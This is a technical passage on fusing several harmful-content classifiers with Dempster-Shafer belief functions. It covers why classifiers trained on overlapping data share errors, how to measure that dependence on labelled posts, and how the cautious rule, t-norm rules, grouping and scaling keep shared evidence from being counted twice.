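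All the rules that multiply masses also assume that A and B provide independent evidence for the label "harmful". If both learned the same mistake from shared training data, C's low score may be the only correct one, and Dempster's rule will count the mistake twice. A plain average limits the effect of the mistake, as does Denœux's cautious rule, which counts repeated evidence only once.

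## Whether classifiers trained on overlapping data are independent

Dempster's rule lets detectors A and B reinforce each other on the assumption that no evidence is counted twice. Two random samples with no members in common meet this assumption. Dempster's own example of sources that violate it, quoted by Denœux, is the "opinions of different people based on overlapping experiences". Two classifiers trained on the same labelled comments seem very similar to this example.

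Shafer's 1976 book requires "entirely distinct bodies of evidence", a phrase many readers found too vague. Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher, objected that Bayesian theory at least has a way to decide whether data are independent. Shafer replied that a Bayesian also has to judge independence intuitively before using it. *The Logical Foundations Of Evidential Reasoning* (Ruspini, 1986) made the requirement more definite by deriving a generalisation of Dempster's rule from explicit probabilistic assumptions. Classifiers that supply plain probabilities must meet the same requirement as in naive Bayes, that among posts with the same true label, one classifier's score carries no information about another's. A platform can check this on labelled posts.

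An analyst can sometimes rearrange dependent evidence into independent pieces, as Shafer showed by example in *The problem of dependent evidence*, written in 1984 and published in 2016. In the case of the fallen limb, suppose Betty and Sally didn't see it and are both repeating what one neighbour told them. The neighbour is reliable with probability 0.9, and each friend passes on messages reliably with probability 0.95. Either report alone justifies a belief of 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. Combining the two reports by Dempster's rule as if they were independent would give 0.98. Treating the neighbour's word and the two retellings as three separate pieces gives 0.9 × (1 − 0.05²), which is just under 0.90. More friends repeating the story can't raise the belief above 0.9, the neighbour's reliability.

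Classifiers trained on some of the same labels share a source of evidence, and hardly anyone can say how much of a score comes from those labels. Denœux similarly argues that when experts share experiences, the interaction between them is often almost impossible to describe.

### Shared data, similar scores and shared errors

Two classifiers can be dependent in three senses. They may share some training data, their scores may rise and fall together, or, among posts with the same true label, they may misclassify the same ones more often than chance would predict. The shared mistakes are the dependence that makes Dempster's rule unreliable.

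Good classifiers should produce similar scores even if their errors are unrelated. If two detectors are each right on 90% of a balanced sample and their errors are independent, they return the same label for 82% of posts, and their labels have a correlation of 0.64, because both respond to the truth. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.91 between Detoxify and Perspective scores on text from a language model, but this doesn't establish that the two classifiers share errors. High agreement between moderation models is ambiguous for the same reason. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 had an agreement coefficient of 0.82 on moderated posts. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) found that language models matched Bluesky's moderation service on 84% to 91% of posts when judging rudeness, about as often as human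 moderators matched each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures errors instead of overall agreement because two accurate models will agree on many questions just by being right.

Overlapping training data is a reason to suspect that classifiers share errors, but it doesn't prove that they do, because two models can learn different patterns from the same corpus. Classifiers can also share errors without sharing training data, for example when both misclassify sarcasm.

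Running classifiers repeatedly on one post can't establish whether they are independent. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) ran eight classifiers 100 times on each of 20 prompts. Within a prompt, the correlations between their answers were close to zero (−0.10 to 0.15), so the random variation in each call was nearly independent. Across prompts, the correlations reached 0.69. Some of that correlation arises because the correct answer differs between prompts, so an operator has to compare the classifiers' answers across many posts with the same true label.

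### What double counting costs

Duplication is the extreme case. B's discounted evidence on the example post is 0.56 on harmful, 0.14 on benign and 0.30 on ignorance. Suppose the platform enters it several times as if it came from different detectors:

| Copies of B | Harmful | Benign | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.560 | 0.140 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.770 | 0.123 | 0.107 |
| 3 | 0.877 | 0.084 | 0.039 |
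| 5 | 0.966 | 0.029 | 0.005 |

Belief in harm rises from 0.56 to 0.97 although the platform has learned nothing new about the post. The copies also outweigh C's conflicting evidence. Belief in harm is 0.31 when C is combined with one copy of B, but 0.90 when C is combined with five.

Discounting does not prevent this. With a discount rate of 0.3, B can change the ratio between the two plausibilities by a factor of at most 3.3. For five copies of B, the limit is the fifth power of that factor, or about 410. A platform could unintentionally come close to entering one detector five times by buying several services built on the same open model.

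Real detectors fall somewhere between copies and strangers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the arithmetic for two models. If their error rates on a given class are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two detectors each miss 10% of harmful posts and their errors are independent, 1% of harmful posts will get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the share rises to 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09, or 4.6%. The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation.

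This changes how much evidence a second flag adds. Suppose each detector also wrongly flags 10% of benign posts, again with a correlation of 0.4. One flag multiplies the odds of harm by 9. Two flags would multiply them by 81 if the detectors were independent, but with these correlations they multiply them by about 18, so the second flag only doubles the odds. On a stream where 2% of posts are harmful, a post with two flags has a 27% chance of being harmful. Dempster's rule, which assumes independence, would give 62%.

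The correlation between two detectors' errors can be hard to interpret when their error rates differ, because the joint error rate can't exceed the smaller of the two. If one detector misses 10% of harmful posts and the other misses 5%, they can both miss at most 5%, which limits the correlation to about 0.69. A correlation of 0.6 would then mean that the better detector shares nearly all its misses with the other. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report correlation as a share of its maximum. The correlation can also be negative, if one detector tends to catch what the other misses, and such a pair makes fewer joint errors than an independent pair.

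### What moderation classifiers have in common

Overlap in training data is easiest to document for toxicity scorers, many of which were trained on data from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective. That data includes a collection of Wikipedia comments and the Civil Comments archive, which holds comments from news sites. The table draws on *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) and *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026), which both list the training data of systems they tested.

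| Classifier | Known connection |
|---|---|
| Perspective | Made by Jigsaw; Yadav treats it as having seen the Civil Comments labels |
| Detoxify, original | Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments |
| Detoxify, unbiased | Civil Comments |
| s-nlp RoBERTa | Civil Comments, at least in part |
| martin-ha DistilBERT | Civil Comments, at least in part |
| HateBERT, as fine-tuned by Yadav | Abusive text, then Civil Comments |

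A platform could run several of these classifiers and still rely, in effect, on labels from one crowd of raters. Whether the classifiers are independent is a pressing question for current users of Perspective, which shuts down at the end of 2026. Yue and Vance use Detoxify as a stand-in for Perspective, which is sensible when the aim is to reproduce Perspective's behaviour. But that use doesn't justify counting an archived Perspective score and a new Detoxify score as two independent sources.

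A classifier trained on raters' labels also learns the raters' habits. Civil Comments raters saw each comment without the one it answered, so a classifier trained on their votes has learned to judge replies out of context. Yadav's results suggest how much such habits matter. On a sample of Civil Comments, the unbiased Detoxify, Perspective and HateBERT had areas under the curve of 0.95 to 0.97, while five guard models from IBM, Meta, Google and the research institute AI2 ranged from 0.57 to 0.83. The guard models are trained to detect clear policy violations, and they did badly at ranking comments by how many raters would call them toxic. They may well be more independent of the toxicity scorers, but partly because they measure something else.

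The guard models Llama Guard and Shieldstral correspond to the general models Llama 4 and Mistral, so a platform that runs a guard alongside the model it was derived from should expect the two to share some blind spots. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from language models, lists shared model families, training data, prompts and evaluation criteria as causes of dependence. An operator who sends the same policy prompt to three models therefore adds some dependence between their outputs.

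Language models also write a growing share of training labels, and they can make one kind of mistake more often than the other. When GPT-5-mini relabelled a hate speech dataset in *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), it changed the human label from non-hateful to hateful on 748 texts and from hateful to non-hateful on 270. Classifiers trained on such labels could inherit the same bias even if their architectures had nothing in common.

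Classifiers trained on labels from language models may make more of their errors with high confidence. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained classifiers to detect hate speech on TikTok, using labels from either humans or language models. With human labels, 2% to 14% of the classifiers' errors had a confidence above 0.9. The range was 11% to 30% with labels from one language model and 21% to 39% with labels from another. Confident errors become large masses on the wrong answer, so if two detectors learned them from the same labeller, Dempster's rule will do the most harm where their errors overlap.

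### Measured error correlations

Only a few studies have directly measured whether moderation classifiers make independent errors. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) provides the clearest measurement. It tested four language models from Chinese developers on the 3,728 cases of HateCheck, and each had a balanced accuracy above 0.95. All four models misclassified the same 26 cases, compared with about 2.7 expected if their errors had been independent within each type of test case.

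Of those 26 cases, 24 were abuse of individuals or of groups that HateCheck does not treat as protected, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels them non-hateful, but all four models classified them as hateful. Under a policy that bans personal abuse, the models would have been right to flag them. Whether classifiers share errors therefore depends partly on the policy used to define an error, so a platform can't rely on a benchmark that follows someone else's policy to find out.

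Counting only unanimous errors can also miss a weakness that some of the models share. Wang and Song tested the models on sentences that differed only in which of seven groups they named. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek's model missed them 4.4 points more often. Both tended to explain the hostility as personal dislike. MiniMax's model missed only two of the statements about women, so a count of cases that all four models got wrong would include few of the misses that Hy4 and DeepSeek's model shared.

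Yue and Vance tested seven language models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, IBM, Alibaba and AI2 on news comments and found that all of them mistook the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of non-toxic comments with no "you" and 51% of those with four or more, while a single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Even when the researchers set every model to flag as many comments as the crowd raters did, non-toxic comments with four or more uses of "you" were 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to be flagged as those with none. Using models from different developers would not have prevented this shared error.

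Commercial services also share triggers for false alarms. Hartmann and colleagues found that words such as "gay", "disabled" and "hindu" were among those that contributed most to false alarms across the APIs they audited, although Perspective did not make the mistakes on reclaimed slurs that the other services made. Neither study reports pairwise error correlations. No published study seems to report them for the mix of toxicity scorers, APIs and guard models that a platform might run, with separate figures for harmful and benign posts.

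Research on related tasks suggests how strongly classifiers' errors may be correlated. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared the errors of models that classify political texts. It measured the overlap between each pair as the number of documents both models got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong. Between generative language models, the overlap averaged 0.52 on one dataset, compared with about 0.13 if their errors were independent. If all the models had the same error rate, those figures would imply a correlation of roughly 0.6. On another dataset, two of the highest overlaps came from running the same model under different prompts, so adding a second prompt is a weak substitute for adding a second detector.

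Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a larger panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

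The nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Five of them are equivalent to 1.96, and at this correlation no number of judges would be equivalent to more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

Moderation classifiers might be more or less independent than these models. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, which probably raises the correlation compared with a stream of ordinary posts. But the posts that reach several detectors also include many disputed cases, so the comparison is still fair. The 2.18 figure describes the value of an average of votes and can't be plugged into Dempster's rule, but it gives an idea of how much less evidence nine agreeing models can provide than nine independent sources.

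Gorbett and colleagues tested whether choosing models from different families reduces shared errors. They used 15 open-weight models from five families to judge whether fixed claims were true. Their main comparison used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly differed, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind of probe, this share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

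If two detectors each miss 10% of harmful posts, the joint-error formula gives joint misses of 4.2% at a correlation of 0.36 and 3.3% at 0.26. If the detector from the other family misses 15%, joint misses are 4.3% even at the lower correlation, which cancels the gain. Individual pairs in the study ranged from 0.5% to 29%, a much larger spread than the difference between families. An operator should therefore check the error rates and measured overlap of the actual pair before considering who made the models. Better models won't necessarily remove the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found higher correlations among more accurate models.

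Combining classifiers that use different methods looks more promising than combining different brands of the same kind of model. In the study of political texts, generative models shared fewer errors with RoBERTa, an older, smaller language model that researchers fine-tune on labelled examples. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), on sexism in Arabic comments, found that two families of models had similar accuracy but made opposite errors. One family, the fine-tuned encoders, tended to miss sexism that contained no open insult. This is suggestive evidence for pairing a small trained classifier with a prompted language model, provided both are accurate enough.

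### Testing detectors on labelled posts

An operator can measure the dependence with a labelled sample and a spreadsheet:

1. Label posts under the platform's own rules, using posts that none of the detectors saw in training.
2. Separate the harmful posts from the benign ones.
3. On the harmful posts, record each detector's miss rate and the share that each pair misses together. On the benign posts, do the same for false flags.
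4. Compare each joint rate with the product of the two individual rates, and calculate ρ from the joint-error formula.
5. Resample the posts many times to see how much ρ varies by chance.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) assumed that two detectors of AI-written text, an open version of Pangram and Binoculars, were independent given the truth. On 1.77 million pages from before ChatGPT, where nearly every flag was false, both detectors flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their false flags were independent. On AI-written text, however, their misses were correlated, at 0.27 on one benchmark and 0.18 on another. A single correlation for all pages would have hidden this difference, which is why it matters to measure human-written and AI-written text separately.

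A third detector, Pangram 4, came from the same developer as the open version. It missed 36% of the AI-written texts that the open version missed, but only 4% of those the open version caught. The researchers left it out of their model because it would have counted the same evidence twice. They chose Binoculars as the partner because it uses a different method and needs no labelled training data.

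It is easy to neglect the requirement that test posts be absent from the classifiers' training data. In the same study, the open Pangram model's measured detection rate fell from 90% to 73% after test sets that overlapped with its training data were dropped. For the same reason, Civil Comments is unsuitable for testing most of the toxicity scorers in the table above.

Detectors that share no training data can still make correlated errors, because some posts are hard for all of them. Suppose every detector catches the 80% of harmful posts that are obvious, and each misses a random half of the other 20%. The detectors share no data or bias, so their misses on the hard posts are independent of each other. Each detector misses 10% of harmful posts overall, but any two jointly miss 5%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.44. Three detectors jointly miss 2.5%, whereas independence across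 all harmful posts would predict 0.1%.

Dempster's rule fails here as it would with shared training data, because it ignores a post's difficulty. The operator should therefore use the correlation over all harmful posts to decide whether multiplying the masses is safe, without subtracting the part that difficulty explains. Splitting the sample by difficulty can still help find the cause. If the correlation disappears within the easy and hard groups, another detector of similar ability will have the same problem. If it remains, the detectors probably have something else in common, and a different kind of detector may help.

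Kohli ran a version of this check by sorting items into three groups according to how much people disagreed about them, then shuffling each judge's errors within each group. This preserved the differences in difficulty between groups but removed any other link between the judges' errors. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, accounted for little of it. But human disagreement is only a rough guide to what models find hard. An operator can also group posts by language, length or topic. If a recognisable group, such as posts in a particular dialect, is harder to classify, using separate error rates and discounts for that group will remove some of the dependence.

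Mistakes in the reference labels look like errors shared by the detectors. If 2% of the posts labelled harmful are benign, the measured errors of two independent detectors that are each right 90% of the time will have a correlation of about 0.12 solely because of the mislabelling. *What Majority Labels Hide* found that the errors of every model it tested were concentrated on comments where annotators disagreed. In 19 cases, the majority had labelled a demeaning generalisation about women as not sexist, and in 14 of those one annotator had disagreed. A second reviewer should reread the posts that all the detectors got wrong before the operator attributes the errors to the detectors.

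The way the operator collects harmful posts can bias the result in the other direction. If the sample contains only harmful posts that at least one detector flagged, it leaves out the posts that every detector missed, and two independent detectors will seem to have negatively correlated misses. The operator therefore has to sample from posts that no detector flagged as well. On a stream where 2% of posts are harmful, finding 500 harmful ones by random sampling would take about 25,000 labels. The operator needs fewer labels if they label a larger share of high-scoring posts and a smaller random share of low-scoring ones, then weight each post by the inverse of its probability of being chosen.

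Five hundred harmful posts is a reasonable target for testing two detectors that each miss about 10% of such posts. Both detectors should miss the same post about 5 times if their misses are independent and about 23 times if the correlation is 0.4, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. With 100 harmful posts, the expected counts are 1 and 4.6, and chance could explain the difference.

With graded scores, the operator can check independence more directly. On the worked example's evenly split queue, A's calibrated score of 0.9 and B's of 0.8 imply a 97% chance of harm if the classifiers are independent. The operator can collect posts with roughly those two scores and count how many are harmful. If only 90% are, B adds almost nothing to A. This check measures the probability the platform will act on, but it needs many posts for each combination of scores.

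Gorbett and colleagues also offer a partial check for shared errors that needs no labels. To adapt it to prompted guard models, one would ask each model separately whether a post breaks a rule and whether the post complies. Exactly one answer should be yes. If two models answer yes to both questions, they must have made the same mistake on one of them. The check misses cases where both models give the same consistent but wrong pair of answers. In the original tests on text outputs, it caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors, so finding few of them does not prove that the models are independent.

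## Combining classifiers that are not independent

If a test on labelled posts shows that A and B share errors, the operator needs a rule that combines them without counting their shared evidence twice. The rule should at least be idempotent, meaning that combining a mass function with itself leaves it unchanged. Destercke and Dubois, in *Idempotent merging of Belief Functions*, describe this as the usual requirement when the dependence between sources is poorly understood. Dempster's rule is not idempotent, since combining five copies of B raised belief in harm from 0.56 to 0.97. Averaging is idempotent, but a detector with no evidence dilutes the evidence from the others.

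### The cautious rule

Denœux designed the cautious rule to be idempotent and independent of order. It starts by separating each detector's evidence for harmful from its evidence for benign. Each answer gets a weight:

w(answer) = m(frame) / [m(answer) + m(frame)]

A smaller weight means stronger evidence. A's weight for harmful is 0.10 / 0.91, or 0.11, so its evidence for harm is as strong as a statement from a witness who is reliable with probability 0.89. Its weight for benign is 0.53, so its evidence for benign is only as strong as a statement from a witness who is reliable with probability 0.47. Combining the two statements by Dempster's rule gives A's masses exactly.

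Dempster's rule multiplies the weights for each answer across the detectors. The cautious rule takes the smallest one instead:

| | Weight for harmful | Weight for benign |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.110 | 0.526 |
| B | 0.349 | 0.682 |
| C | 0.714 | 0.217 |
| Dempster's rule (product) | 0.027 | 0.078 |
| Cautious rule (smallest) | 0.110 | 0.217 |

To turn the combined weights w_H and w_B back into masses:

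S = w_H + w_B − w_H × w_B

m(harmful) = (1 − w_H) × w_B / S

m(benign) = (1 − w_B) × w_H / S

m(frame) = w_H × w_B / S

The cautious rule gives 0.638 for harmful, 0.283 for benign and 0.079 for ignorance, compared with 0.735, 0.245 and 0.021 under Dempster's rule. Belief in harm is lower because B now adds nothing. A has stronger evidence than B for both answers, so the result is the same as using A alone.

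Denœux derives the rule from the principle of committing to no more than the evidence supports. If all the sources are reliable, the combined evidence for each answer should be at least as strong as any one source's evidence for it, so the combined weight can't exceed the smallest weight. The least committed choice is the smallest weight itself. The derivation depends on the sources being reliable, so the operator still has to discount the detectors first.

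Repeating the same evidence has no effect. Combining five copies of B gives B's original masses, and combining C with B gives a belief in harm of 0.29 whether B appears once or five times. Under Dempster's rule, that belief rose from 0.31 with one copy of B to 0.90 with five. A detector with all its mass on ignorance has a weight of 1 for both answers, so it doesn't change the result either.

### Corroboration that the rule discards

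Taking the smallest weight removes independent agreement along with the duplication. Suppose two detectors both use the same list of slurs, which justifies a mass of 0.5 on harmful. Each also has its own model, trained on separate data, and these justify masses of 0.6 and 0.4 on harmful. All the remaining mass is ignorance. The detectors' weights for harmful are 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

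Counting each of the three pieces once gives a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12, or a belief of 0.88. Dempster's rule gives 0.94 because it counts the list twice. The cautious rule counts the list once but also drops the second detector's own model, so it gives 0.80. In the example where Betty and Sally repeat a neighbour's story, the correct value is just under 0.90. The cautious rule gives 0.855, and Dempster's rule gives 0.98.

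When detectors are independent, the cautious rule discards more evidence as their number grows. Suppose nine detectors each put 0.9 on benign, one puts 0.9 on harmful, and each assigns the remaining 0.1 to ignorance. The rule returns a tie, just as it would if only one detector had said benign and one had said harmful. That is right if the nine are copies of one model, but if they are independent, the rule discards eight pieces of evidence.

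The same thing happens on a stream where 2% of posts are harmful. Three detectors that each score a post 0.2 justified a 97% probability of harm if they were independent and 20% if they were copies. The cautious rule gives 20% in both cases. (The prior has no ignorance, so its weights are zero and the operator has to add it afterwards by Dempster's rule.)

A less obvious problem arises when the operator enters scores as plain probabilities and barely discounts them. For example, a fourth detector that scores every post 0.5 and has a discount rate of 0.01 would have masses of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. Its weight would be about 0.02 for both answers, which is smaller than any weight in the table. The cautious rule would therefore return the fourth detector's masses, and A, B and C would have no effect. Dempster's rule would give a belief in harm of 0.74, almost the same as without the fourth detector.

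The weights treat an even score as strong evidence for both answers. The likelihood-based conversion from the first step avoids this by putting mass only on the answer that a score favours, so an even score is treated as pure ignorance. Applied to A, B and C with the same discounts, it gives a belief in harm of 0.54 under the cautious rule and 0.73 under Dempster's. An operator who uses the cautious rule should build the masses this way.

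The cautious rule's conflict is also hard to interpret. In one of Denœux's examples, the unnormalised cautious rule leaves 0.61 on the empty set, compared with 0.27 for Smets's version of Dempster's rule. An operator who uses conflict as a warning should calculate κ from the original masses.

In *Classifier fusion within the belief function framework using dependent combination rules*, Trabelsi, Elouedi and Lefèvre tested a version meant to keep conflict useful. It mixes the unnormalised and normalised cautious results, and retains more of the conflict when the classifiers' mass functions are far apart. On each of six small public datasets, they combined four classifiers trained on the same data. The mixed rule's masses were closer to the truth than the unnormalised rule's on all six, and the mixed rule was at least as accurate as the normalised rule at every threshold for rejecting conflicting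 cases.

The design of both comparisons favoured the mixed rule. Mass on the empty set counts as distance from the truth, and the unnormalised rule puts the most mass there. The normalised rule puts none there, so it had to label every case, including hard ones that the mixed rule could reject. The study didn't include Dempster's rule, so it doesn't show whether any cautious rule was worth using on those datasets.

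### Rules between the two extremes

Most pairs of detectors are neither copies nor independent, which suggests a rule somewhere between taking the product and taking the minimum. Both operations are triangular norms, or t-norms, a class of functions that mathematicians use to combine numbers between 0 and 1. Denœux shows that other t-norms also yield valid combination rules. One convenient set, the Frank family, has a single parameter s. For two weights x and y, and s between 0 and 1:

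combined weight = log_s [1 + (sˣ − 1)(sʸ − 1) / (s − 1)]

At s = 1 the formula becomes the product, which is Dempster's rule, and at s = 0 it becomes the minimum, which is the cautious rule. The example post gives:

| s | Harmful | Benign | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Dempster) | 0.735 | 0.245 | 0.021 |
| 0.1 | 0.694 | 0.264 | 0.042 |
| 0.01 | 0.670 | 0.270 | 0.059 |
| 0 (cautious) | 0.638 | 0.283 | 0.079 |

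Even s = 0.01 gives results far from those of the cautious rule, so an operator searching for the best s should try powers of ten rather than evenly spaced values.

Denœux tested three of these rules in a simulation with two classes and ten features, each acting as a separate source. Every feature averaged 0 in one class and 1 in the other. Within each class, nine of the features had a pairwise correlation of 0, 0.5 or 0.9, and the tenth was independent of them. For each correlation, Denœux classified 5,000 cases per class and plotted the true detection rate against the false alarm rate.

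The unnormalised version of Dempster's rule performed best when all the features were independent, and the cautious rule did better when nine of them were correlated. The rule with s = 0.01 came between them in all three settings. Denœux reported these results as curves, without error rates, so they show how the rules ranked but not how much the difference would matter to a platform.

The design of the simulation explains the order. At a correlation of 0.9, the nine related features carry about as much information as 1.1 independent ones, so multiplying their evidence gives each about eight times the influence it should have compared with the tenth. A platform with several toxicity scorers trained on Civil Comments and one unrelated guard model could be in a similar position. But its detectors would differ in accuracy and need calibration, whereas Denœux's sources had known distributions.

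### Fitting the rule and grouping the classifiers

The value of s can be chosen using labelled data. Quost, Denœux and Masson proposed learning the rule this way in *Adapting a Combination Rule to Non-Independent Information Sources* (2008). The operator tries many values of s when combining the classifiers' outputs on labelled cases, and keeps the value with the lowest error on the pignistic criterion, which Elouedi and colleagues used to choose discount rates.

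Their early tests used five synthetic and five real datasets, with a separate classifier trained on each feature. The fitted rule was never Dempster's, and on four datasets it was the cautious rule. The fitted rule had a lower error rate than Dempster's on eight datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on five of them. Dempster's rule did better on the other two, but not significantly. Ensembles with one classifier per feature are unusual, and moderation detectors all take the whole post as input, so a platform can't assume that its own fitted value would be as far from 1.

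Fitting also needs enough data. As an illustration, Denœux generated a target from two mass functions with s = 0.5, added a little noise, and then estimated s at about 0.33. One example isn't enough to estimate s precisely, and discounting makes this harder because a higher discount rate and a lower s both weaken the combined evidence. The operator should fit the discount rates and s together and check the result on posts not used in the fitting.

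A single value of s treats every pair of detectors as equally dependent, which is wrong for a platform with four related toxicity scorers and one guard model. *Classifier fusion in the Dempster-Shafer framework using optimized t-norm based combination rules* (Quost, Masson and Denœux, 2011) added a second method for this case. This method groups classifiers with similar outputs, then fits one rule for combining classifiers within a group and another for combining the groups. On synthetic and real datasets, a single fitted rule generally did better than any fixed rule, including Dempster's, and grouping improved the results further.

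If A and B share training data and C doesn't, the simplest grouped combination uses the cautious rule for A and B, then Dempster's rule to add C. For the example post, the first step returns A's masses, so the second gives the earlier result for A and C alone, with a belief in harm of 0.573.

This belief in harm is lower than the 0.638 from applying the cautious rule to all three, because the grouped method counts A's slight evidence for benign along with C's. The fully cautious method drops A's evidence for benign because C's is stronger. Using the cautious rule everywhere is therefore not always the more conservative choice, and it ignores whatever independence C has.

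Grouping detectors by similar outputs can put two accurate detectors in the same group even if their errors are unrelated. Fitting the within-group rule can correct this if the fitted rule is close to Dempster's. An operator who sets the rules by hand should group detectors by shared errors on posts with the same true label.

Neither the cautious rule nor any other is guaranteed to suit a particular set of detectors. Le Hégarat-Mascle, André and Reynaud, in *On the interest of having different combination rules*, compared several, including Dempster's, Dubois and Prade's and the cautious rule, and found none systematically better. They let the rules compete and combined the resulting decisions. That seems excessive for a frame with two answers, where one fitted parameter already covers the range from the cautious rule to Dempster's.

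### Choosing the joint masses with the least conflict

Dempster's rule fills in a table by multiplying two detectors' masses. In *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources*, Cattaneo allows any non-negative entries, as long as the rows add up to the first detector's masses and the columns to the second's. Each such table corresponds to a different dependence between the detectors. Cattaneo chooses the table with the least conflict, and breaks ties by choosing the one that leaves the combined mass on the largest sets. Linear programming can find this table.

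A and B can be combined this way without conflict. The result is 0.81 for harmful, 0.14 for benign and 0.05 for ignorance, which keeps the higher of the two detectors' beliefs in each answer. Cattaneo wants new evidence to lower an existing belief only if the sources really are incompatible. Dempster's rule can lower a belief even when two sources give identical masses.

A and C are incompatible, because A's belief in harm is 0.81 while C's plausibility for it is 0.28. The smallest possible conflict is the difference, 0.53, compared with 0.59 under Dempster's rule. Normalising the remaining mass gives 0.596 to harmful, 0.404 to benign and none to ignorance. Adding B, which requires a three-dimensional table, doesn't change these numbers.

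The loss of ignorance is a serious drawback for moderation. On a harmful-or-benign frame, it happens whenever two detectors are incompatible in this sense. When Betty and Sally contradict each other, Cattaneo's rule gives 0.5 to each story and leaves no ignorance, while Dempster's rule leaves about 0.05. A platform that sends posts to reviewers when ignorance is high would therefore miss the posts on which its detectors disagree most.

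Cattaneo also proves that no rule of this form can be both idempotent and associative. The cautious rule has both properties only because it works on weights instead of filling in a joint table. With Cattaneo's rule, the operator would have to store every detector's masses and combine them all at once.

### Dropping detectors or scaling their evidence

The simplest remedy is to keep only one detector from each family, whichever does best on the platform's own labelled posts. In the example, the platform would drop B and combine A with C, which gives the same 0.573 as grouping without having to run B. The cautious rule instead uses the detector with the strongest evidence on each post, so with several noisy detectors it tends to use the one with the most extreme error.

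Dropping a detector loses any evidence that only it had. The operator could instead keep both detectors and scale their evidence down. Because Dempster's rule multiplies weights, raising a detector's weights to a power between 0 and 1 reduces its evidence by that proportion. The power could be the effective number of sources divided by the actual number. With the formula Kohli used for panels of language models, two detectors whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 count as 2 / 1.4, or 1.43 sources, so the power is 0.71. Applying this power to A and B and then adding C at full strength gives a belief in harm of 0.583.

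The formula describes how much an average of votes varies, so there is no guarantee that it gives the right power for evidence. The earlier pair of detectors with 10% error rates and the same correlation of 0.4 provides a check. If both flag a post on a stream where 2% of posts are harmful, the methods give:

| Method | Factor applied to the odds of harm | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 81 | 62% |
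| Effective number of 1.43 | 23 | 32% |
| Measured joint error rates (correct) | 18 | 27% |
| Cautious rule | 9 | 16% |

Scaling removes most of the error from Dempster's rule but still overstates the evidence slightly. The correct factor of 18 corresponds to about 1.33 independent flags. The cautious rule understates the evidence because it gives the second flag no weight, although that flag doubles the odds.

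An operator who has measured the joint error rates can treat the two detectors as a single source instead of using an approximation. This source has four possible outputs (both flag, only the first flags, only the second flags, neither flags), each with its own likelihood ratio, and the operator combines it with the other sources by Dempster's rule. With three or four related detectors, there are soon too many outputs to estimate their likelihood ratios reliably from the labels. Scaling, a fitted t-norm, or a model trained on all the scores (stacking) is then more practical.

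Chebbah, Martin and Ben Yaghlane (2015) propose measuring how independent sources are and using a combination rule that takes this into account. A platform could do a simple version of this by taking a weighted average of the results of Dempster's rule and the cautious rule, with the measured independence as the weight on Dempster's. At a weight of one half, belief in harm for the example post would be 0.69. As with the effective number, a measure of independence does not automatically translate into an amount of evidence, so the operator has to check it against labelled posts.

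### When dependence improves the label

Dependent classifiers can produce more accurate labels than independent ones when Dempster's rule combines them. Take three detectors that return only labels and are each right on two thirds of posts, on a queue that is half harmful. With equal discounts, Dempster's rule favours whichever label has two or more votes. The accuracy of that label depends on how the errors overlap:

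| How the errors fall | Accuracy of the combined label |
|---|---|
| Exactly one detector is wrong on every post | 100% |
| Errors are independent | 74% |
| Errors always occur in pairs | 50% |

In the first row, the detectors are strongly dependent, but the dependence helps because two of them are always right when the third is wrong. Even shared errors do not always make the majority label less accurate. On a set of hard posts where each detector is right only 40% of the time, the majority label from three independent detectors would be right 35% of the time, compared with 40% for three copies of one detector.

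The label depends only on which answer has more belief, so it can stay the same even when the amount of belief is wrong. Five copies of B make belief in harm far too high, but a single copy already favours "harmful", so the label doesn't change.

Suppose the operator enters each of the three detectors' votes as a probability of two thirds. When the detectors split two to one, Dempster's rule gives the majority label a belief of 0.67, which is correct if their errors are independent. The rule gives the same 0.67 if the errors are dependent, but that belief can then be too low or too high. If exactly one detector is wrong on every post, the majority is always right, and if errors always occur in pairs, the majority in a split vote is always wrong.

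A platform that only needs a label for each post could choose detectors by the accuracy of their combined label and ignore whether the detectors are independent. If the platform removes posts above a certain probability, or sends uncertain ones to reviewers, it also needs the probability to be accurate. It can calibrate the combined output as it would a single detector's score.

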